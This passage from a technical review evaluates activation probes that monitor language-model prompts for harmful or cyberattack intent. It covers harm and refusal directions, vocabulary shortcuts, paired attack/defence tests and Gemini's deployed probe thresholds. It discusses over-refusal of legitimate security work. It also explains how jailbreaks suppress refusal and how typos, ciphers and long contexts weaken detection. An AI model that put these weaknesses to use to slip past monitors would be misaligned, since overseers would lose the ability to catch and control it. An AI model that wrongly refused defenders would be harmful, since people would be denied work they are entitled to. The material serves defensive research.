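At a 1% false positive rate, this direction caught 79.7% of the harmful prompts on average, almost the same share as the invented detector A at its strict threshold. Llorente-Saguer also ran other detectors on the same prompts. Zhao and colleagues built one of them, Latent Guard, from their harmfulness signal, and the last three in the table are separate language models trained to flag unsafe text.

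| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (average of 12 models) | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Adjusted direction (average of 12 models) | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 0.939 | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 0.998 | 99.6% |

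The adjustment raised AUROC by only 0.007 but added 9 percentage points to the share of harmful prompts caught. Two of the dedicated classifiers did better than any direction, but they require running a second large model. The test contained 750 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate means that seven or eight were wrongly flagged. Llorente-Saguer also chose the detection thresholds using the test prompts, and a threshold fixed in advance could perform somewhat differently.

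Removing the refusal direction, and with it the ability to refuse, left the harm signal almost intact, with an AUROC within 0.003 of that in the instruction-trained versions. The signal was also nearly as strong in the base models, which suggests that it comes largely from learning to predict text and that safety training adds little to it. For most families, a direction found in the base model still worked in the later versions. The exception was Gemma-3, where the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the instruction-trained version at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 75.1% for a direction found in that version itself. An operator who retrains a model would therefore have to check the probe again.

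The data can't fully support the word "intent" in the paper's title. The harmful examples came from AdvBench, which contains direct instructions to do harm, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, which contains everyday instructions. All the AdvBench prompts ended in a full stop and almost none of the Alpaca prompts did, so a classifier based only on the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before measuring anything else, but the prompts still differed in topic and phrasing, and a direction could separate them by those differences as easily as by a full stop.

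The direction carried over to harmful prompts from two collections that he had not used to find it. It also separated harmful prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. It is therefore not specific to one dataset. However, it separated harmful prompts from these lookalikes slightly better than from everyday instructions, even though the lookalikes should have been harder. A difference in style between the collections might explain this. The tests covered only single, undisguised English prompts.

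### Two readings of the same activations

A model produces an activation, which is a list of numbers, for each token in a prompt. To compare prompts of different lengths, a researcher has to reduce each prompt's activations to a single list. Llorente-Saguer tried two ways. Max pooling keeps the highest value at each position in the list across all tokens. Last-token reading keeps only the activation at the end of the prompt, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. For a three-token prompt with activations (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 1), max pooling gives (3, 2) and last-token reading gives (0, 1).

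He applied both to the same layer of the four instruction-trained models, with the same prompts in the same chat template. The resulting harm directions were about 73 degrees apart on average (a cosine of about 0.29). Two random directions in a space with about a thousand dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so the overlap was real but small.

Part of the reason is that the two methods collect different information. Max pooling keeps the strongest response to anything in the request, so one alarming phrase early on can determine much of the result. The last-token method reads activations just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that they group by whether the model will refuse. The angle between the directions may therefore partly reflect the difference between recognising harm and refusing. Max pooling also combines numbers from different tokens,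 so its output may not match any activation the model computed.

The two methods found different directions. If the model represented intent along one direction and both methods had found it, their results should have been nearly the same. Each direction still ranked prompts well when applied to the other method's activations, with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted a new one, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02 under max pooling but fell by 0.19 to 0.40 under last-token reading.

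Many directions can therefore separate these harmful and harmless prompts, and a high score doesn't show that the model uses any of them. Llorente-Saguer draws the same conclusion and leaves open whether the two directions reflect one underlying feature or separate ones. Anyone who called one of them "the intent direction" would have to explain why the name doesn't also fit the other, which detects harmful prompts about as well.

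### Recognition without enforcement

A separate harm signal is useful to a safeguard if it persists when refusal fails. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security, 2026), Liu, He and colleagues looked for such cases in seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a small probe at each layer and applied it to jailbreak versions of harmful prompts. For many of these prompts, probes in the intermediate layers detected harm even though the model complied. The signal often weakened in later layers. Liu and colleagues call this the recognition–enforcement gap.

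They also asked Qwen2.5-7B directly whether prompts were harmful, and it was right 64.7% of the time on average over four test sets. A detector that combined the model's activations from several layers was right 90.5% of the time. The gap overstates how much information in its activations the model fails to use when answering, because the detector was trained on labelled examples and the model had no such training for the question.

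"Recognition" also overstates what the probes measure. The harmful training prompts described sexually explicit images, while the harmless ones described scenes at home in a similar sentence structure. In Qwen3-4B, probes could separate them after the first layer, when the model has combined information from different words only once. At that stage, vocabulary probably explains most of the difference. Liu and colleagues treat the probe scores as a diagnostic signal and do not claim that they show causal recognition of intent.

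Chua and colleagues' results also support a gap between recognising harm and refusing. They measured the harm and refusal signals on three kinds of jailbreak before the model began to answer. One kind left the harm signal high and suppressed refusal, another suppressed the harm signal, and the third suppressed both. During the first 32 tokens of the answer, the harm signal returned strongly for two of the three and more weakly for the other. They then trained models so that either signal would raise the other. Successful attacks fell by a factor of about 4.7 on each of the two main models, and refusals of harmless prompts didn't rise. This is better evidence for the gap than probe scores alone, because strengthening the connection between the signals changed what the models did.

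In security work, however, many attackers do not need a jailbreak, and a plain request for help with a known software flaw may produce no suppressed harm signal in the model to recover. If the model represents a tester's request and an intruder's request the same way, better enforcement would only make it refuse both more consistently.

### Few matched attack and defence tasks

Most of these experiments compare prompts that differ in several ways at once. Chua and colleagues also took their harmful prompts from AdvBench, and their harmless ones came from a set of general conversations. The example prompts in Zhao and colleagues' slides are about a bomb and a cake. A direction that separates such prompts could represent harmfulness, dangerous subject matter or the vocabulary that goes with that subject matter. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes for malicious prompts fail to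 generalise for similar reasons. Security requests make the problem worse, because a defender's request usually shares its subject and most of its words with an attacker's.

None of these studies of harm and refusal directions reports results separately for cybersecurity prompts. Joad and colleagues' 11 groups include one for help with crimes in general but none for computer security. Maskey and colleagues use a request for a guide to hacking a government database as an example of a harmful prompt, but don't pair it with a defensive request about the same database. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. Average results may therefore not apply to security, and a direction found mostly on prompts about weapons, drugs and fraud could fit exploit requests poorly.

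*SAFER* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found a feature that directly concerns hacking. A language model described the feature as responding to unsafe content, including instructions for cybercrime and creating exploits. A human described it more broadly, as active in contexts related to cybersecurity, including malware and the theft of information. A defender's incident report would fit only the human description. The two example requests shown for the feature are about fraud in online marketplaces and rigging an online vote, which suggests that it covers online wrongdoing more generally. Without examples of legitimate security work, readers can't tell which description is right.

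*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) provides some evidence about refusal on security prompts, based on models' answers rather than their activations. It found that refusals of defenders' requests were more closely associated with similarity in meaning to harmful text than with particular keywords. Models may therefore refuse defenders because their requests are similar in meaning to attackers' requests, and the same similarity could raise a harm signal.

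Separating harm from refusal would help defenders most if a wrongly refused security request produced a strong refusal signal and a weak harm signal, as the harmless instructions did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. An operator could then find the mistake and let the request through. This would work only if the harm signal were weaker for the defender's request than for an attacker's. The published comparisons of bombs with cakes, or explicit images with living rooms, don't test that.

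## September 2025 to September 2026: Do probes read intent or vocabulary?

A fairer test would compare requests for the same output and change only the purpose or the wording. The four invented prompts below all ask for a list of computers. Two state an attacker's purpose and two state a defender's, and each purpose appears once in alarming words and once in neutral ones. Two imaginary probes score each prompt from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

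| Purpose and wording | Prompt | Probe that follows purpose | Probe that follows vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, alarming | List the vulnerable machines on this company's network so I can hack them. | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Attack, neutral | List the outdated machines on this company's network so I can get in unnoticed. | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Defence, alarming | List the vulnerable machines on this company's network so I can fix them before criminals hack them. | 0.1 | 0.9 |
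| Defence, neutral | List the outdated machines on this company's network so I can update them. | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Many test sets contain mostly alarming attacks and neutral everyday requests, like the top and bottom rows. Each of these two prompts gets the same score from both probes, so both probes would reach an AUROC of 1 on prompts like these. Only the middle rows show which property a probe detects.

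A real probe may respond to both. With A and D for attack and defence, and a and n for alarming and neutral wording, a researcher can measure each effect separately:

purpose effect = ½(s_Aa + s_An) − ½(s_Da + s_Dn)

wording effect = ½(s_Aa + s_Da) − ½(s_An + s_Dn)

Scores of 0.95, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10, in the order of the table, give a purpose effect of 0.45 and a wording effect of 0.40. Such a probe detects something about purpose, but its threshold would have to be between 0.55 and 0.60 to separate exploit-writing from defensive analysis, and a defender who wrote a little more dramatically would cross it.

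Text also conveys purpose only through words, so a probe could learn just that "fix" and "update" are harmless words. To check for this, a researcher would have to repeat the test with many phrasings absent from the probe's training data. Even a large purpose effect would show only that the probe responds to the stated purpose.

### Unfamiliar datasets

*False Sense of Security*, which first appeared in September 2025, tested whether probes still work on prompts from new collections. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. On fresh prompts from the same collections as the training data, accuracy was above 98%. They then tried the probes on two unfamiliar harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and a harmless one, Dolly. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with Alpaca as the harmless training data:

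| Harmful training data | Accuracy on familiar collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

Across the seven models, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on the harmful collections and by 4 to 21 points on Dolly.

Each unfamiliar collection contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe's accuracy on it depends heavily on the threshold, and the low accuracies don't prove that the probes had lost all information about harm. But the Gemma-3-27B probe whose harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, compared with 1.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and none of those in HarmBench. It may have learned to separate questions from commands, since AdvBench and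 HarmBench consist largely of commands, as do the harmless prompts in Alpaca.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the problem across 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material a model will read), and ordinary emails and questions. Researchers usually pool such data and split it at random, so nearly every test prompt closely resembles prompts in the training set. Several of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious and several entirely harmless, so a classifier could correctly label the prompts in an email collection as harmless by recognising their format, without having learned anything about attacks.

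A probe can take this shortcut because a prompt's dataset can be identified from the model's activations. Fomin trained a classifier to do this, and it was right 89.1% of the time using ordinary activations and 96.6% using sparse features. To prevent the malicious-prompt probe from relying on the shortcut, he held out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Across four models, the difference was 8.0 to 16.5 points. The difference remained when he used only datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts.

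An AUROC of 0.912 is still far better than guessing, but performance varied widely across datasets. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. It also caught 98.9% of a collection of injections aimed at AI agents, while the probe for a small Qwen model caught none of them. An operator couldn't infer from the average how either probe would handle security work.

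Fomin also looked for the features responsible, by measuring how much of its weight in the classifier each sparse feature kept when one dataset was missing from training:

r_j = the smallest value of w_j(without dataset i) / w_j(with all datasets), over all i

Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama, 14 kept less than half their weight in at least one case. Removing all 14 lowered the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore showed that these shortcuts exist, but not that they cause the difference. None of the seven standard corrections he tried eliminated it.

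Small changes within familiar data can matter too. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that about three ordinary typing errors per message cut the detection rate of a probe that uses a single token from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false positive rate.

### Words and sentence patterns

To find out what the probes had learned instead of harm, *False Sense of Security* compared them with Naive Bayes classifiers, which use counts of words and short phrases rather than activations. On familiar collections, the classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) likewise reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic text and jailbreaks from word patterns alone.

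Such comparisons show that a detector can pass these tests by counting words, so passing them is no evidence that a probe detects intent. They don't show that the probe itself relies on word counts, because two detectors can reach the same score in different ways. Changing the prompts and measuring how the probe's output changes is better evidence of what it detects.

The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified only 20.6% of the edited AdvBench prompts as harmless and flagged the rest as harmful. Across three models and four prompt collections, accuracy on edited prompts ranged from 8% to 37%.

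In this test, the probes kept flagging prompts after the dangerous word was gone, so they were responding more to the form of the sentence than to harmful vocabulary. When GPT-4o then rephrased the edited prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which the paper presents as confirmation that the probes depended on phrasing. The probes may instead have tended to classify anything unfamiliar as harmless, as they did with HarmBench. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would help distinguish the two explanations.

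The paper also found that the probes relied on individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, such as "How to kill a Python process".

When asked directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. This suggests that the probes fail because of how researchers train them, and that better training could improve them.

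Later experiments found that probes detect more than word counts. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of harmful requests on data from a source they had not used in training. The activation-based detectors reached AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, while one based on word frequencies reached 0.607. This comparison is fairer than the one with Naive Bayes because it tested both kinds of detector on unfamiliar data.

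*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a similar advantage for probes on a different task, predicting which capabilities a query requires. On ordinary queries, probes on Llama-3.1-8B were right 94.0% of the time and a word-counting classifier 83.3%. On 220 queries with misleading surface words, the figures were 60.5% and 38.6%. Vocabulary can't easily explain the probes' advantage on these misleading queries. Neither experiment tested whether probes have the same advantage in distinguishing attack from defence.

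### A reversed ranking after word removal

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes safety probes as "sophisticated keyword counters". In its tests, removing the words that best predicted the label lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several models.

A probe with no remaining information would have an AUROC of about 0.5. At 0.10, a random harmless prompt outranks a random harmful one 90% of the time. Reversing the sign of every score s reverses the ranking:

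AUROC(−s) = 1 − AUROC(s)

The same probe with its sign reversed would therefore score above 0.90 on the altered prompts. The activations still contained information that separated the two groups, but the probe now ranked the groups in reverse order.

*MIRAGE* (2026) describes another reversed score that remained useful. Its probe detected signs that a model was encoding data. In 126 scenarios, including attacks that used tools to smuggle data out, the average score was 0.11 for attacks and 0.62 for harmless tasks. The paper attributes this to the model planning to leave the encoding to a tool, so its own activations showed little sign of encoding, while harmless computing tasks produced some.

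Removing words can reverse a probe's ranking of harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose a probe adds 5 points for an alarming word and subtracts 1 for a phrasing that happens to accompany such words. A harmful prompt with both scores 4, and a harmless prompt with neither scores 0. Without the alarming word, the harmful prompt scores −1 and falls below the harmless one. A strong reversed ranking could come from habits of phrasing, the topic, or gaps left by the removal, so it isn't evidence of intent either.

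The experiment shows that the original ranking depended heavily on the removed words. It can't show that the model lacks a representation of intent, partly because the words that predict the label may be the ones that state the purpose. Without "hack", a human reader could no longer tell what the user wanted in the first of the four prompts above. Training a new probe on the altered prompts would show how much separable information they still contain, and asking people to classify them would show whether the purpose is still recognizable.

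### Pairs with shared vocabulary

Paired prompts can express different purposes with exactly the same words, as in "Help the administrator lock out the intruder" and "Help the intruder lock out the administrator." A classifier that only counts words must give both prompts the same score, so a probe that consistently scores the second higher is using word order or meaning.

*The Illusion of Intent* tests probes on pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. The test exposed further weaknesses in ordinary probes. The researchers then trained probes on such pairs, a method they call Contrastive Intent Probing. In a pilot study, these probes were substantially more robust than ordinary ones on pairs with the same vocabulary. This evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that the activations contained a useful difference that ordinary training had missed.

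Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, ran a larger test with 450 pairs of requests. Each pair contrasted a harmful action with legitimate work on the same topic, in a similar form though not in identical words. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed every one by hand. He built probes for five models by a method close to Llorente-Saguer's, using prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful prompts from AdvBench. He then applied the probes unchanged to the pairs. The main group of 70 pairs gave these results:

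| Measure | Range across five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC on AdvBench against harmless XSTest prompts | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC on the paired requests | 0.701–0.860 |
| Pairs in which the harmful request scored higher | 83–93% |
| Harmful requests caught | 94–100% |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | 69–99% |

The probes usually ranked the two requests in a pair correctly, but at their original thresholds they blocked most of the legitimate requests. Scores differed more between pairs than within them, as they did for Melo and colleagues' flawed and repaired programs. Even with new thresholds chosen on other pairs, the average error rate was 23% to 33%. Other classifiers trained on the same broad data blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

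Unlike the probes in *False Sense of Security*, the five probes rarely blocked XSTest prompts, which are innocent questions containing an alarming word. Legitimate work on dangerous subjects did mislead them, which suggests that they respond more to topic than to individual trigger words. Detectors based only on words also did worse on the pairs than on the broad data.

Training on labelled pairs recovered the distinction in all three models Schwarz tried it on. As in the pilot study of paired training, the activations contained information about the requested action, but the probe trained on broad data didn't use it well. This is encouraging for detecting activity or stated purpose. One of Schwarz's examples contrasts analysing malware during an authorised investigation with adapting it for unauthorised use. A probe could learn to separate those descriptions, but it couldn't check whether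 the work was actually authorised.

### A safe–unsafe direction within cybersecurity

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, tested linear probes on PolyGuard, a benchmark of safe and unsafe prompts in eight domains, including cybersecurity and code. For each domain, they found the layer where a single direction best separated the two classes and trained a probe there on 500 examples. On Llama-3.2-3B, the probes' F1 scores were about 0.96 for both cybersecurity and code. The best of four ready-made safety classifiers scored 0.88 on cybersecurity and 0.65 on code.

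The safe and unsafe prompts came from the same domain, so the broad topic of security can't explain the separation. The result is therefore more relevant to defenders than one from comparing prompts about bombs with prompts about cakes. It also shows that a detector trained on a few hundred examples from the right domain can outperform a general classifier.

However, the "single direction" differs between domains. Ermellino and colleagues trained and tested each probe within one domain, so the results don't show that a direction found in finance would work in cybersecurity. The training and test prompts also came from the same benchmark, so the probes could have used the kind of shortcut that Fomin measured. A probe on BERT-base, a much smaller and older model, already scored 0.83 to 0.87 on the cybersecurity prompts, so much of the separation may not require a sophisticated understanding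 of purpose. Kramár and colleagues' work on Gemini tests the defenders' case more directly, because it measured errors on harmless security prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Ermellino and colleagues also describe a causal test. They subtracted the probe's direction from the activations of prompts it had correctly flagged, then applied the same probe again. With w for the probe's weights, ŵ for w scaled to length 1, and α for the strength, the new score before the sigmoid is

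w·(x − αŵ) + b = w·x + b − α|w|

A larger α must lower this score and eventually turn "unsafe" into "safe", whatever the direction represents. A random direction has little effect because it is nearly perpendicular to w. The test changed only the probe's classification. The model never wrote an answer from the altered activations, unlike in Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiments. The paper nevertheless interprets the change as evidence that the direction controls the model's internal safety state.

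### Evidence from several segments

A few technical terms can also cause a false alarm in a long, otherwise harmless conversation, because many probes score each token and let the highest scores dominate. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, published in April 2026, describes a method that requires several parts of the text to support the alarm.

It averages the scores over windows of 16 consecutive tokens and then averages the K highest-scoring windows:

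z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / K

The main experiments used K = 8. To illustrate with K = 4, suppose the top windows score 8, 0, 0 and 0 in one conversation and 3, 3, 3 and 3 in another. A probe that used only the maximum would rank the first conversation higher, at 8 to 3, whereas averaging the four scores ranks the second higher, at 3 to 2. During training, the method also penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations to discourage isolated peaks.

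At a 1% false positive rate, the method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes. This is a relative increase, so a detection rate of 60%, for example, would rise to about 81%. The gain came from how the probe combined evidence, which suggests that some errors blamed on vocabulary come from combining evidence poorly.

An experiment with ciphers gives further evidence against a purely surface-level explanation. Researchers encoded prompts so that the letters no longer spelled the original words. When the model couldn't read the cipher, a probe trained on plain text performed close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.60. After they fine-tuned the model to understand the cipher, the same probe reached up to 0.989. The probe must have detected something the model recovered from the text, but that could still be the meaning of individual words rather than the purpose of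 the whole request.

The main tests covered biology and chemistry, not cybersecurity, and the method still did worse on professional conversations full of specialist terms. That weakness matters for security work because a penetration tester may discuss exploits and stolen passwords in every message. Requiring evidence from several segments would therefore do little to distinguish the tester's conversation from an intruder's.

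## January 2026: Google DeepMind tests probes on attack and defence prompts

Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that could flag when users ask Gemini, Google's commercial model, for help with cyberattacks, whereas researchers built most of the probes described so far to learn what probing can detect. The study informed Google's later use of such probes, but the paper gives no error rates from the live system. It reports errors separately for attack prompts and for harmless security prompts that resemble them, which few other studies do.

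The probes use activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. They cover only the input, so they classify the user's request and not the model's reply.

### Attack prompts and hard negatives

Security experts chose and labelled the short attack prompts, such as "How do I execute a SQL injection attack", which means entering database commands through a website's input field. The experts also assembled short hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble attacks. Some are questions about past incidents, such as how intruders got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Others are requests to check code for flaws during secure development, or questions from learners on platforms that teach security.

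Two further sets contain synthetic conversations. The attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous messages and become openly malicious after several turns. The hard negatives develop similarly but never become malicious, so a detector that reacts to the early messages will wrongly flag them.

The researchers made the long prompts by placing a short request before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The nine test sets, four of them harmless, consist of these long prompts, ordinary short prompts and two sets of disguised attacks.

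The training data was small by comparison, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that it also included hard negatives, but they don't list these separately, so readers can't tell how many defensive examples the probes were trained on. According to the paper's list of datasets, they set the threshold using only ordinary prompts and short attacks, with no hard negatives.

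### Averages, attention and rolling windows

A probe has to combine its scores for the n tokens of a prompt into one. The simplest design averages them:

s = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

An attention probe learns which tokens should count for more. It first passes each activation x through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter list of numbers y. It then uses one learned direction, v, to give each token a value and another, q, to give it a weight:

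s = (a₁(v·y₁) + a₂(v·y₂) + … + aₙ(v·yₙ)) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ), where aⱼ = e^(q·yⱼ)

The full probe adds up several such scores, each with its own v and q.

Both designs can miss a short harmful passage in a long text, because the harmless tokens outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose that a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 20 harmful tokens with a value of 10 each, all other tokens have a value of −1, and the probe flags any score above 0. If the attention probe gives each harmful token 400 times the weight of a harmless one, the passage has a total weight of 8,000, against almost 900,000 for everything else. The score is therefore below 0, and the probe misses the passage.

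A rolling-window probe avoids this problem. It computes the weighted average separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. McKenzie and colleagues had introduced a version without attention weights in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). Since the harmful passage in the example fills a whole window, its score doesn't depend on the length of the prompt:

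| Probe | Score for a 100-token prompt | Score for a 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Attention | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| Rolling window | 10 | 10 |

The measured errors on long prompts follow the same pattern. The last row of the next table is for MultiMax, a design that uses single tokens instead of windows. Each of its 20 parts keeps the highest value of any token, and the probe adds up these 20 values.

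| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Rolling window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax with 20 parts | 0.0% | 82.14% |

The attention probe missed most of the attacks in these results and raised no false alarms, although Kramár and colleagues describe its weakness on long texts as a tendency to raise them. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the training resources. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well after training on short prompts alone. The MultiMax result shows the danger of false alarms on long texts, because a harmless text can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens and any one of them might be mistaken for a harmful one.

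Keeping the highest token score could also make a probe wrongly flag defensive prompts, although the study doesn't test this. A language model computes each token's activation from that token and the ones before it. If a user writes "List the vulnerable machines on this network so I can fix them", the activations for "vulnerable machines" can't reflect the reason that follows. If those words score high, the maximum stays high even when later tokens are harmless, whereas those tokens would lower an average. Stating the reason first avoids this problem because every later activation can reflect it.

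### Errors on security prompts

Kramár and colleagues also designed probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The best one used both the highest and the lowest values across the text. For further experiments, however, they chose the rolling-window probe, which reliably beat the older designs and had an overall error statistically indistinguishable from that of the AlphaEvolve probe.

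They compared the probes with Gemini models that read each prompt as text, with instructions to judge whether it sought help with an attack. These were the errors on the short security prompts:

| Detector | Hard negatives flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 6.71% | 8.58% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 5.37% | 9.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 14.09% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 6.71% | 16.01% |

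The selected probe missed as many attacks as Flash but raised fewer than half as many false alarms. It raised as many false alarms as Pro but missed about half as many attacks. This is a strong result for a detector that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

The comparison doesn't show that activations contain information missing from the text. The probes were trained on examples the experts had labelled, while the Gemini models were given only written instructions, so some of the probes' advantage may come from fitting these particular experts' judgements. Kramár and colleagues did try eight other sets of instructions, but none reduced both kinds of error.

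The percentages are consistent with a test set of just 149 short hard negatives, of which the selected probe would have flagged ten, the AlphaEvolve probe eight and Flash 21. A difference of two prompts is no reason to prefer the AlphaEvolve probe, but the gap between the probes and Flash is harder to attribute to chance.

On conversations with several turns, the selected probe flagged 11.48% of the hard negatives and missed 26.25% of the attacks, while Flash flagged 19.67% and missed 13.51%. The probe raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks, so its advantage on short prompts doesn't carry over to conversations. It had only 41 multi-turn attacks to learn from. Deliberate evasion also remained a problem for all the detectors.

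### The headline error of 2.6%

The paper ranks detectors by a single number, the test error, which combines the error rates E on the nine sets:

test error = (w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w₉E₉) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₉)

E is the false positive rate for a harmless set and the false negative rate for an attack set. The stated weights are 50 for ordinary traffic, 5 for attacks and 2 for hard negatives. The selected probe's test error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro.

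These weights make sense for a company whose users mostly don't ask about security. Suppose 10,000 of every million prompts concern security. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts, which would mean about 6,900 false alarms among the other 990,000. Even if all 10,000 security prompts were harmless and the probe flagged them as often as the hard negatives, they would add only 671 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues explain that they almost never want to flag ordinary prompts, but that an occasional false alarm on a hard negative is acceptable.

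For the same reason, the test error is a very poor measure of whether a probe can tell defenders from attackers. The exact weights are also uncertain. Applying the stated weights to the selected probe's nine published error rates gives about 4.2%, not 2.64%. If each attack set instead has a weight of 2, the formula gives 2.6% for the selected probe and reproduces the totals for Flash and Pro. With either weight, the two sets of hard negatives account for less than 4% of the total.

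Using the weights that fit the published totals, we estimate that if the selected probe had flagged every hard negative in both sets, with no other change, its test error would have risen to about 5.8%. That is still lower than the averaging probe's 6.18%, even though the selected probe would have been useless to anyone who does security work. If it had made no mistakes on hard negatives, its test error would have fallen by only about 0.3 percentage points.

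An appendix repeats the analysis with a weight of 1 for missed attacks, which favours a stricter threshold. At that threshold, the selected design flagged 2.01% of short hard negatives and missed 16.71% of short attacks. An operator can therefore cut false alarms on defenders by more than two-thirds if it accepts nearly twice as many missed attacks.

### How many flags would be correct

To judge what these rates mean for defenders, an operator also has to know what share of security prompts are attacks. Call this share π. If a detector catches a share r of the attacks and flags a share f of the harmless prompts, then

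share of flags that are correct = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The paper doesn't report π for Gemini, so this example assumes 1%. Of 10,000 security prompts, 100 would be attacks and 9,900 harmless. The selected probe would catch about 91 of the attacks (100 × 0.9142) and flag about 664 harmless prompts (9,900 × 0.0671). Only 91 of its 755 flags, or about 12%, would be correct.

If 10% of security prompts were attacks, the same probe would catch about 914 attacks and flag about 604 harmless prompts, so 60% of its flags would be correct. This percentage rises when attacks are more common, even though the probe is no better.

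| Detector | Correct flags if 1% are attacks | Correct flags if 10% are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 91 of 755 (12%) | 914 of 1,518 (60%) |
| Selected design, stricter setting | 83 of 282 (30%) | 833 of 1,014 (82%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 91 of 1,486 (6%) | 914 of 2,182 (42%) |

These figures are rough because the test set is small. If the probe flagged ten of 149 hard negatives, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 12%. If 1% of prompts were attacks, 20% of flags would be correct at the lower rate and 7% at the higher rate.

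The calculation also treats every harmless security prompt as a hard negative, like the ones the experts picked because they resemble attacks. Routine questions about passwords or software updates would probably cause fewer false alarms, so the estimate is pessimistic for security questions in general. It may be about right, or even too optimistic, for penetration testers, whose requests resemble attacks more often.

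A 12% share could be acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer look. If the system refused every flagged request, it would turn away about seven defenders for each attacker it stopped.

### The cascade

A cascade uses the probe as a first check that takes little compute, and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, flags it if the score is at or above τ₂, and uses the language model's classification if the score is in between. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the system lets through a request that scores 0.05, flags one that scores 0.95, and sends one that scores 0.6 to the language model.

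Anthropic had already reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that probes work well as the first stage of such a system. Kramár and colleagues added a method for choosing the two thresholds. It starts by assuming that the language model classifies every case, then sorts the cases by the probe's score. Calls to the language model can be saved by letting the probe clear the lowest-scoring cases or flag the highest-scoring ones. At each step, the method chooses the option that adds the least error per call saved.

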